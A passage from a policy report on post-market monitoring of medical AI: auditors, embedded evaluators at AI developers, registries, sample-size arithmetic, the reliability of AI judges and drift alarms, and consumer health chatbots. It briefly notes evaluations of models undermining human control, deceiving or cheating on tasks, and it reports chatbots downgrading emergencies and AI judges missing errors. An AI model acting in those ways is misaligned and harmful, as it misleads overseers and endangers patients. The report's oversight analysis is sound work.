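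For monitoring after release, timing is a bigger weakness of the laboratories than any of these. The proposal included monitoring, but most of the discussion concerned testing before a hospital buys, and an update to the underlying model can make those test results out of date. A laboratory could rerun its tests after every update, but it would need notice of the change and someone to pay for the work.

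### Notified bodies as continuing auditors

The EU already has private auditors, called notified bodies, with power over medical devices. If a notified body finds that a manufacturer no longer meets the rules, and the manufacturer doesn't fix the problem in time, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. Without a valid certificate, the manufacturer cannot keep selling the device in the EU.

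However, the manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays the fees. In the best-known failure, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse for years without discovering that it was filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The EU responded partly by introducing unannounced visits, which the Commission's reform would cut back.

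An annual audit also mainly covers the manufacturer's procedures. An auditor could ask the maker of a dosing app how it follows up misheard readings, and whether it retested the app after the last update to the language model. If the answers were poor, the auditor could insist on changes. But the auditor would not learn of a seizure that nobody had reported to the company. Auditors also have no role with a general chatbot, or with a scribe whose maker did its own certification.

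### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models also agree to let outsiders examine a model after release. According to Samwald and colleagues, evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They can also read any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Developers do not have to give this access for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

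The code protects evaluators fairly well. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer may not retaliate against those who follow its disclosure rules. The developer may delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

These terms would suit a health auditor, but the access is for studying systemic risks, and wrong insulin doses may not count as a systemic risk. The access also covers only the model, not what happened to patients. An evaluator who found that a model often mixes up two brands of insulin could publish the result, but could not tell whether anyone had been hurt or make the developer fix the error.

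An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She was talking about AI agents, but the same is true of an AI scribe, where a bad microphone can introduce an error and a dose check can catch one.

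#### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading developers have given outsiders more access than the code requires. In October 2026, Anthropic let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, work in its offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

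In November, METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this arrangement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Health auditors should publish a similar table, but they should not accept redactions on this scale, because a hospital choosing an AI scribe needs to see the error rate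 and how the auditor measured it.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

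The terms of embedded assessments vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

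None of these evaluations includes health in its announced scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. METR's report on Anthropic covered how much AI speeds up AI research. An evaluator could come across a dangerous medical answer, but none is assigned to check medical advice such as insulin doses.

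Placing evaluators inside companies could still be useful for health. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behavior, as on its model. If a user tells a chatbot that she had a seizure after following its advice, an evaluator inside the company could find out what happens next, such as whether she gets an automatic apology or a doctor reviews the conversation. Testing the model from outside would not reveal this.

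#### Whether these evaluators are independent

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank examiner represents a government that can penalize the bank. The charge that METR lacks independence looks somewhat weaker now that METR has contradicted Anthropic in print.

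Goodfire is a less clear case of independent auditing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Funding will be a problem for any larger program. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. It set a target of December 15 for a proposal on how governments could support them. Public funding would remove evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they audit, but they would still need a legal right of access. Without it, a company could end an awkward audit by asking them to leave.

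### Registries and surveillance networks

The FDA can look for harm from drugs without relying on the manufacturer. Congress required an active surveillance system in 2007, and the FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative the next year. Insurers and health care providers keep their own data but put them into a common format, so analysts can run the same query on each data set without pooling the records. Coleman and Pencina credit Sentinel with detecting bleeding risks from anticoagulants and heart failure risks from some diabetes drugs, but note that it has also had failures.

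Registries do similar work for implants. In 2007, Australia's national joint registry found that patients with one type of artificial hip, DePuy's ASR, needed repeat surgery unusually often. A surgeon who had implanted a few dozen could easily have missed this. But the registry could not order a recall, and DePuy did not recall the hip worldwide until 2010. A language model might go through many versions during a three-year delay like this.

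These systems work because the records identify the product each patient received. A pharmacy claim shows which drug was dispensed, and a joint registry lists the make of each hip implant. A medical note may not show that an AI scribe drafted it, let alone which version of the model the scribe used. Hospitals would have to start recording both before a network could compare scribes.

Coleman and Pencina add that an AI tool's performance depends on local conditions more than a drug's does. If one hospital's patients had more dosing errors than another's, the cause might be the AI scribe or noisier rooms. A network for monitoring AI would therefore need details about each product and how staff use it, which Sentinel's design doesn't provide.

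### The Paragon proposal

Coleman and Pencina's own plan combines a registry with extra surveillance only for medical devices that are both capable of meaningful harm and unpredictable, meaning they can give different outputs for the same input. The Paragon Health Institute, where Coleman works, published the plan, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health. The two argue that monitoring every device equally would use scarce staff and money on products that need little watching, and that the extra cost would hurt small hospitals most.

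They propose three levels of surveillance:

- **Existing safety reports**, adapted to record AI's part in an event, would be enough for predictable or low-risk devices.
- **Periodic revalidation** would apply mainly to devices that keep learning from new data. The manufacturer would repeat its premarket tests one, three, six and twelve months after installation and then once a year, and the hospital would see the results.
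- **Performance monitoring** would apply to devices that are unpredictable by design, including those built on language models. Hospitals would continuously track errors in real outputs, such as invented facts.

Software at each hospital would send totals, without patients' identities, to a registry shared by everyone who uses the same device. Companies that sell electronic records could help build the registry but should not run it, because many of them also sell AI. Participation would be voluntary, and malpractice insurers might contribute money because they benefit when fewer patients are hurt. The FDA would set broad goals and leave the daily work to others. Coleman and Pencina quote Robert Califf, the agency's former commissioner, saying that monitoring AI after release "is not something the FDA can do on its own."

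It makes sense to concentrate on the riskiest products, such as a dosing app with a language model, but unpredictability is a doubtful way to identify them because a device can be consistently wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the failures the paper cites, is a statistical formula that gives the same score whenever it receives the same data. It could qualify for extra surveillance under another of the paper's criteria if its training data did not resemble a hospital's patients, but someone would first have to discover the mismatch. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's warning that companies design around sharp boundaries also applies here.

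The plan also gives up some of the independence that makes outside auditing attractive. Hospitals and manufacturers would review a bad trend first and pass it to the FDA if they thought the device was responsible. Coleman and Pencina reasonably want to spare the agency false alarms caused by local conditions, but their plan leaves the first judgment to the organizations that sold and bought the product. The registry could send its totals to the FDA at the same time as to hospitals and manufacturers, and the manufacturer could add its explanation later.

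Voluntary participation is another weak point, since a company that suspects its product is bad has the least reason to join. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations to persuade manufacturers to join. The same fear could keep some away, because a registry creates evidence that a patient's lawyer might use. Hospitals could counter this by refusing to buy from companies that stay out, but that works only if enough hospitals do it.

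The proposal is also aimed at medical devices, but many scribes and chatbots are not devices. Coleman and Pencina acknowledge that it is unclear who is responsible for monitoring AI scribes. Because their registry would be voluntary, hospitals that use the same scribe could start one without waiting for the FDA.

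## Which party can detect harm

A duty to monitor achieves little if the party that holds it cannot detect harm. To establish that a wrong dose recorded by an AI scribe hurt a patient, someone has to know what the doctor said, what the model wrote, what staff did with the note and what happened to the patient. No party routinely has all of this information.

| Party | Inputs and outputs | What happened to the patient | Number of cases |
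|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Full conversations in its own chatbot; at most the requests and responses from other companies' products | Rarely, unless a user comes back and says | Very large |
| Product maker | Drafts, and recordings if it keeps them | Sometimes, such as the next blood sugar reading in a dosing app | All its customers |
| Hospital | Final notes; drafts and recordings only if the vendor supplies them | Usually, if the patient returns to the same hospital | One site |
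| Clinician | Each output they use | Their own patients, while they are treating them | Perhaps 20 notes a day |
| Auditor | Whatever others agree, or have a legal duty, to hand over | Only with access to health records | Varies |

Even the hospital can miss some outcomes. If the woman has her seizure while visiting relatives, an ambulance may take her to a hospital that has never used the scribe.

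### How many outputs reviewers must check

Rare errors are hard to find even with full access. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error once in 10,000 notes. If the error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen notes contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is roughly 3 ÷ p, so reviewers need about 30,000 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A hospital that reviews 200 notes a month would take 12.5 years to review that many, but 100 such hospitals pooling their reviews would take about six weeks.

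Detecting a change requires a different formula. Suppose an upstream update raises the rate of all errors, serious or not, from 1% to 2%. The number of outputs to review in each period, before and after the update, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power). The formula gives about 2,300 outputs to review in each period. Small changes take far more reviewing than large ones because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

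| Aim | Outputs to review | One hospital (200 a month) | 100 hospitals (20,000 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs | 30,000 | 12.5 years | 6 weeks |
| See at least three such errors, enough to suggest a pattern | 63,000 | 26 years | 3 months |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 in each period | 1 year per period | 4 days per period |
| Detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 in each period | 98 years per period | 1 year per period |

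These figures assume that reviewers choose outputs independently and at random, and recognize every error they read. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, however, doctors caught only about 30% of serious errors. At that rate, reviewers would need to read 100,000 notes to find one, instead of 30,000.

The formulas also apply only if the tool stays the same during each period. If its model changes every three months, one hospital can review only 600 notes from each version. Finding no errors in those notes would show only that that version's error rate is probably below 1 in 200.

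Pooling reviews helps detect faults that hospitals share. But if the scribe makes errors only with one hospital's note template, in one note in 100, that hospital would need about 300 reviews, which would take six weeks, to see an error. Reviews at the other 99 hospitals would not help.

A hospital can save effort by reviewing only the notes most likely to contain serious errors. Suppose 1 note in 10,000 has a serious error, all of these errors involve insulin, and one note in ten mentions insulin. The error rate among insulin notes is then 1 in 1,000. A hospital that produces 2,000 notes a month could review all 200 of its insulin notes and have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error within 15 months, but it would learn nothing about errors with other drugs.

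### AI models as judges

Software could do much of the reading. *Artificial Authority* describes an experiment in which physicians took about ten minutes to evaluate each summary of a patient's record, while a language model took 22 seconds. At those speeds, 30,000 summaries would take physicians 5,000 hours and the model 183 hours.

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of such judges. In the 13 studies they compared on agreement, judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Judges generally did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. For example, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians when the judge sorted real exchanges between patients and an AI into four categories.

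Raw agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge when errors are rare. If one note in 10,000 is dangerous, a judge that calls every note safe would agree with experts on the other 9,999 and miss the dangerous one. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and raw agreement was 80% in the study with the lowest kappa.

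An LLM judge's performance depends heavily on the information it is given. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, had AI agents carry out tasks in a simulated health record system, then planted 416 errors in copies of their successful runs. Six judges that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When given each agent's actions and reasoning and the data from the health record, the two best judges flagged 85% and 89% of the faulty runs, and only 3% and 5% of the correct ones.

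Although MedGemma is tuned for medicine, it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Ghafouri also examined 40 "safe" verdicts and found that in nine of them, the judge had flagged a reported value as contradicting the record but still passed the run.

LLM judges often miss omissions in scribes' notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one accurate and one flawed. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it left something out, where chance would give 50%. Omissions are the most common type of scribe error in published audits. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

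Even that method would miss the error if speech recognition had transcribed a dose of "fourteen" as "40", because the note would match the transcript.

Results also depend on the choice of judge. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) found that judges caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors in German letters to patients, depending on the model and its instructions. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to make models less overconfident. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge's ratings, and by 13.1 points according to those of a judge from another company. Three clinicians reviewed a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts. Compared with their review, the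 first judge caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 45% of the safe ones. A vendor that switched judges could therefore report fewer errors even if its model had not improved.

Judges are better suited to choosing which notes people should read than to counting errors. Suppose a judge flags 85% of notes with serious errors and 3% of the rest, as one of Ghafouri's two best did. In 10,000 notes with one serious error, it would probably flag the error, along with about 300 notes without one. A hospital with 2,000 notes a month could screen them all and have a person read the 60 or so that were flagged. It would then have a 95% chance of finding a one-in-10,000 error within 18 months, compared with 12.5 years for random review, and 100 such hospitals together would need less than a week. This assumes that the judge does as well on real notes as on simulated tasks. It may not, since none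 of the alarm thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on test notes carried over to notes from real vendors. People would therefore also need to check a sample of the notes the judge didn't flag.

### Drift alarms and silent trials

Drift alarms can work without human review, but many are unreliable when there are few records. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five methods over 30 simulated days, using census data with no drift. The population stability index, a popular method, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on fewer than two days on average with 200. A hospital with 2,000 notes a month produces fewer than 100 per working day, so this alarm would go off almost daily. Another method rarely gave false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced later.

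According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), alarms based on accuracy are better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring because someone has to supply the right answers. Alarms based on inputs don't need those answers. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to detect changes in patients' characteristics and laboratory tests without knowing whether each prediction was correct. That study concerned models that predict outcomes from structured records. An input alarm would be much less useful for the scribe, because a new version of the model could start confusing "fourteen" with "forty" even though doctors and patients spoke as before.

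*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. The monitoring system tracked image quality, how often the AI reported each finding, and how often human readers accepted its results. The X-rays stayed at each trust, and only summary figures went to a central dashboard.

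Readers' agreement with the AI was stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as possible automation bias, but it could also mean that readers had learned when to trust the products. The study did not check the diagnoses, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. Still, the experiment shows that hospitals can share monitoring results without sharing patients' images.

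A silent trial runs an AI tool on real cases without showing clinicians the results, so reviewers can find errors before the tool affects anyone's care. Li and colleagues recommend such trials for AI judges as well. Silent trials would be particularly useful after an upstream update, because a product maker could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and have people read only the notes in which the doses differ. Reviewers would find new dosing errors with little reading, but would miss errors that both versions make.

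Real cases matter because laboratory tests can overstate how well a tool works. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the maker of the TORTUS scribe describes a filter that removes invented content from notes. The filter cut the share of text passages with invented content from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. A silent trial would have revealed this difference before launch, although it could not show whether doctors notice the remaining errors.

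### Product failure or implementation failure

Finding an error does not show who is responsible for it. In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, how to monitor generative AI devices after release. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reports that one member, the psychologist Jessica Jackson, said monitoring should be able to distinguish product failure from implementation failure. The product is at fault if the scribe writes "40" for "fourteen" wherever people use it, but the implementation is at fault if this happens only in a clinic that put the microphone beside a noisy printer. Retraining the model would be the wrong remedy in the second case.

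The distinction matters to regulators. According to the meeting's minutes, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative-AI Enabled Devices* (2024), committee member Thomas Radman asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall when a device works well elsewhere. Keith Dreyer, a radiology expert from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested that the FDA consider giving local users responsibilities of their own. The committee wanted reports to cover implementation failures as well as errors and clinical outcomes, and supported a central system for sharing the reports.

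The committee also discussed tracking clinicians' corrections, which cost little to collect. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, described a review of 3,000 reports in which 4.8% of the AI's drafts contained a clinically significant error. After radiologists edited them, 1% did (another passage in the minutes gives 0.5%). But Peter Elkin, a committee member, warned that a clinician's correction can be wrong. Tracking corrections also cannot detect errors that clinicians miss.

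The distinction between product and implementation is less clear for language models than for most devices, because their safety depends so much on how they are set up. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions. With no reference material, the models gave answers that could cause significant harm 12.0% of the time. The rate fell to 2.6% when they were given a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, but no real product has such material. A multi-step search system was more accurate than a simpler one (78.1% against 76.0%) but gave more of these potentially harmful answers (10.3% against 9.6%).

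Overall, the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family for 8%. The questions were multiple-choice, so these percentages may not apply to clinical notes, but they are another reason to test the setup that staff use, and not only the bare model.

### The AI Airlock exercise on surveillance and change

British regulators examined the related problem of how to monitor a product that keeps changing. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the views of participants at a February 2026 workshop, not agency policy. The participants considered an NHS tool that summarizes patient records, a skin cancer triage tool, and software that helps identify inherited eye diseases.

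Participants thought a predetermined change control plan could cover small changes to a language model's instructions, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor. For a rare disease, that could rule out many changes, because each hospital sees few patients and confirming a diagnosis can take a long time.

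They were also concerned about small changes that add up, and the sample-size formula supports this concern. Suppose five updates each raise the error rate by a tenth, taking it from 1% to 1.6%. Detecting the first step, from 1% to 1.1%, would take about 163,000 reviewed outputs in each period, while detecting the whole rise would take only about 5,400. A manufacturer should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it.

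Participants doubted that clinicians would keep reviewing the NHS tool's summaries as carefully once they got used to it. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how often they give feedback, though a shorter review may only mean that the summaries have improved. In the MHRA case studies, the maker of the scribe TORTUS says there is no established way to detect when a scribe's behavior drifts beyond its intended purpose, and that detection relies largely on users reading the output.

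### Which harms each party could find

| Kind of harm | Who could find it | What they would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious mistake in one patient's care | Clinician | An up-to-date patient record |
| A common fault at one site | Hospital | Drafts, recordings and the model version from the vendor |
| A rare fault across many sites | Product maker, or hospitals that pool their reviews | Review results in a standard format |
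| A new fault after an upstream update | Product maker | Notice of the update and access to the old version |
| A weakness in a model that several products share | Model developer, auditor, or a hospital using capability-based monitoring | Error reports from every product, with the model version |
| Harm that appears days or weeks later | Hospital or a public network with health records | A record of which AI tool and version the patient's care involved |

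Each party can detect harms that the others would probably miss, so giving the whole duty to one of them would leave some harms undetected. Sharing data would close some of the gaps. If 100 hospitals pooled their review counts in a monitoring commons, they could detect in six weeks a harm that one hospital might not detect in a decade.

Adding a few details about each site, such as its microphones and note templates, would help distinguish product failures from implementation failures. The FDA's committee wanted results to go back to community hospitals too, perhaps through registries. One member, Thomas Maddox, warned that heavy monitoring requirements could prevent small and rural hospitals from using AI at all. That is a reason to ask these hospitals to report counts rather than to maintain a data science team.

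Counts can show that there is a fault but not what caused it, so someone also has to keep the underlying records long enough to investigate. In the NHS experiment, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late to analyse its images and AI findings.

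## Who monitors when people ask a chatbot directly

A hundred hospitals can pool their reviews to find an AI scribe's rare errors, but nobody can do this for a chatbot that people use at home. No hospital chose it, no clinician reads its answers, and if it is not a medical device, nobody has a manufacturer's duties. If the woman with diabetes takes 40 units of insulin on a chatbot's advice, the conversation is the only record that connects the dose to the chatbot, and only she and the developer have it.

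### Health features and their stated purpose

OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to American adults in July 2026, on free and paid plans. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health, and ChatGPT asks permission before using either in an answer unless the user has turned those requests off. At launch, free users got the GPT-5.5 Instant model and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suggests using the feature to compare a new lab result with earlier ones or to prepare for an appointment.

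Claude has a Health mode, which was still in beta when Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it. Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March 2026, and Google has tested a health coach based on Gemini in its Fitbit app. On September 29 the White House launched America.gov, a government chatbot advertised as answering only from official sources. Gounder asked it 37 questions for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and found that it got some wrong.

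Developers describe these products carefully. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, published in January, says the feature "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Executives repeated this at the July launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm describes Claude in almost the same words.

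Such wording may not keep these products outside US device law, because the FDA can also infer a product's purpose from how the company advertises it. OpenAI promotes its newer models as better at recognizing when someone needs urgent care, which closely resembles triage. If the FDA decided that triage was the product's purpose, the exclusion for decision support software would not apply, because it covers only advice to professionals.

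Even then, the FDA would have trouble deciding which conversations counted as use of the device. OpenAI first tried a separate space for health, but more than 70% of the early testers' health conversations took place outside it. Someone planning dinner might mention an allergy, for example. OpenAI therefore made connected records available throughout ChatGPT, with the user's permission.

### The FDA's November 2025 meeting

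The FDA had a good opportunity to discuss general chatbots in November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to consider generative AI devices for mental health. But the chair, Ami Bhatt, set broadly available tools aside at the start, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription app that uses a language model to treat adults with major depression. According to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members wanted data on symptoms and use over time after release, safeguards against the app drifting from its intended purpose, and a way for the prescriber to see how the patient was using it. A person who discusses depression with ChatGPT has no prescriber to receive that information.

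Members of the public raised the excluded products anyway. Two academics, Agnew and Ong, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance to people at risk of suicide. Celi and Hilel, from MIT, asked the FDA to make companies provide an interface through which outsiders could test mental health tools with simulated patients in crisis. Such an interface would be just as useful for testing a general chatbot. Testers could learn how a model can fail, but not how often it fails real users or what happens to those users.

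### What developers measure and publish

The most informative public figures on mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With help from clinicians, the company defined worrying conversations and estimated how often they occur. The last column of the table is based on 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

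| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when events are rare. Suppose 1,500 users in a million are planning suicide. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 1,200 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged two in 1,000, the false cases would outnumber the real ones.

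These rates describe users and don't measure how well ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI mostly reported answer quality as relative improvements. It estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate answers in live suicide and self-harm conversations by 65%, but didn't give the rate before or after. On a deliberately difficult set of test conversations about suicide, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a well-run monitor would be applying a rather loose standard.

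OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT's answers to ordinary health questions, using automated systems that flag possible factual errors in live traffic (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). The share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. That is probably a real improvement, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell how large the remaining problem is. OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week. For every billion responses, a 71% fall from 10% would leave 29 million flagged, while the same fall from 0.1% would leave 290,000.

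A factuality monitor could also miss the woman's overdose, because an answer that repeats an outdated prescription from her connected records would match those records.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows the user a banner with crisis services. In tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that posed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations, which are closer to how a person in distress would use it. The post gives no rate from live use. An Anthropic study of emotional conversations found that Claude resisted the user's requests in less than 10% of coaching and counseling chats. This could mean that few requests were dangerous, or that Claude was too compliant.

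Developers have started to involve people outside the conversation when a user may be suicidal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk. So OpenAI already has people who review some live conversations and act on them. It could presumably use a similar process when a user writes that she passed out after taking the dose ChatGPT suggested.

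### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly all of these numbers come from the company whose product they describe. Platformer, a technology newsletter, welcomed OpenAI's mental health figures and hoped the company would update them within a year to show whether the harms had become less common. But OpenAI says later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. If the figures fell, an outsider might not be able to tell whether the model had become safer or the definition had become stricter.

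In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic gave outside researchers a limited view of how people use Claude. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote questions, and Claude answered them after reading about 250,000 conversations for each team. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. They were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

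A health researcher could use this method to ask how many users report feeling worse after following Claude's advice. But nobody outside Anthropic could read the conversations to check whether Claude had counted correctly. The system drops any group with too few conversations or users, so a handful of wrong insulin doses might be missing from the results. It does not follow people over time, because each study takes a new random sample. The pilot also left out business customers and companies that build products on Claude.

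Anthropic also warns of the opposite error. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate the harm. A small panel of independent clinicians reading a sample of consenting users' conversations would help with both errors. Anthropic's privacy safeguards seem strong, since specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the published results and failed.

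### Independent tests

Outsiders don't have access to live conversations, so they have to test chatbots themselves. The best study of real people using them is a randomized trial from the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Nearly 1,300 members of the British public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

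*AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a study in which people using a chatbot chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than the comparison group, and were less likely than that group to identify a relevant condition. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94% of cases. Much of the gap arose because users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them.

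Monitoring that relies on test questions can miss this problem, since a model can pass a test of medical knowledge and still be little help to the person using it. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. OpenAI lists better follow-up questions as an improvement in GPT-5.5 Instant, but only a new trial with real users could show whether they change what people do.

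Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested the early version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI released in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's sex or a relative's opinion, which gave 960 responses. ArentFox Schiff reports that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the genuine emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognized textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but sometimes told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to see a doctor within a day or two. When someone in the case played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice would change were almost 12 times higher. In tests involving suicidal thoughts, the crisis message did not appear in 10 of 14 scenarios.

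The 51.6% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, so it is not the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT misses. Written cases also differ from real conversations, in which a user might leave out a vital symptom or the chatbot might ask about it. OpenAI has also replaced the models since. The researchers still found a serious weakness within weeks of the product's release, which is a good argument for giving outsiders early access. Repeating the same 960 prompts after each update would cost very little.

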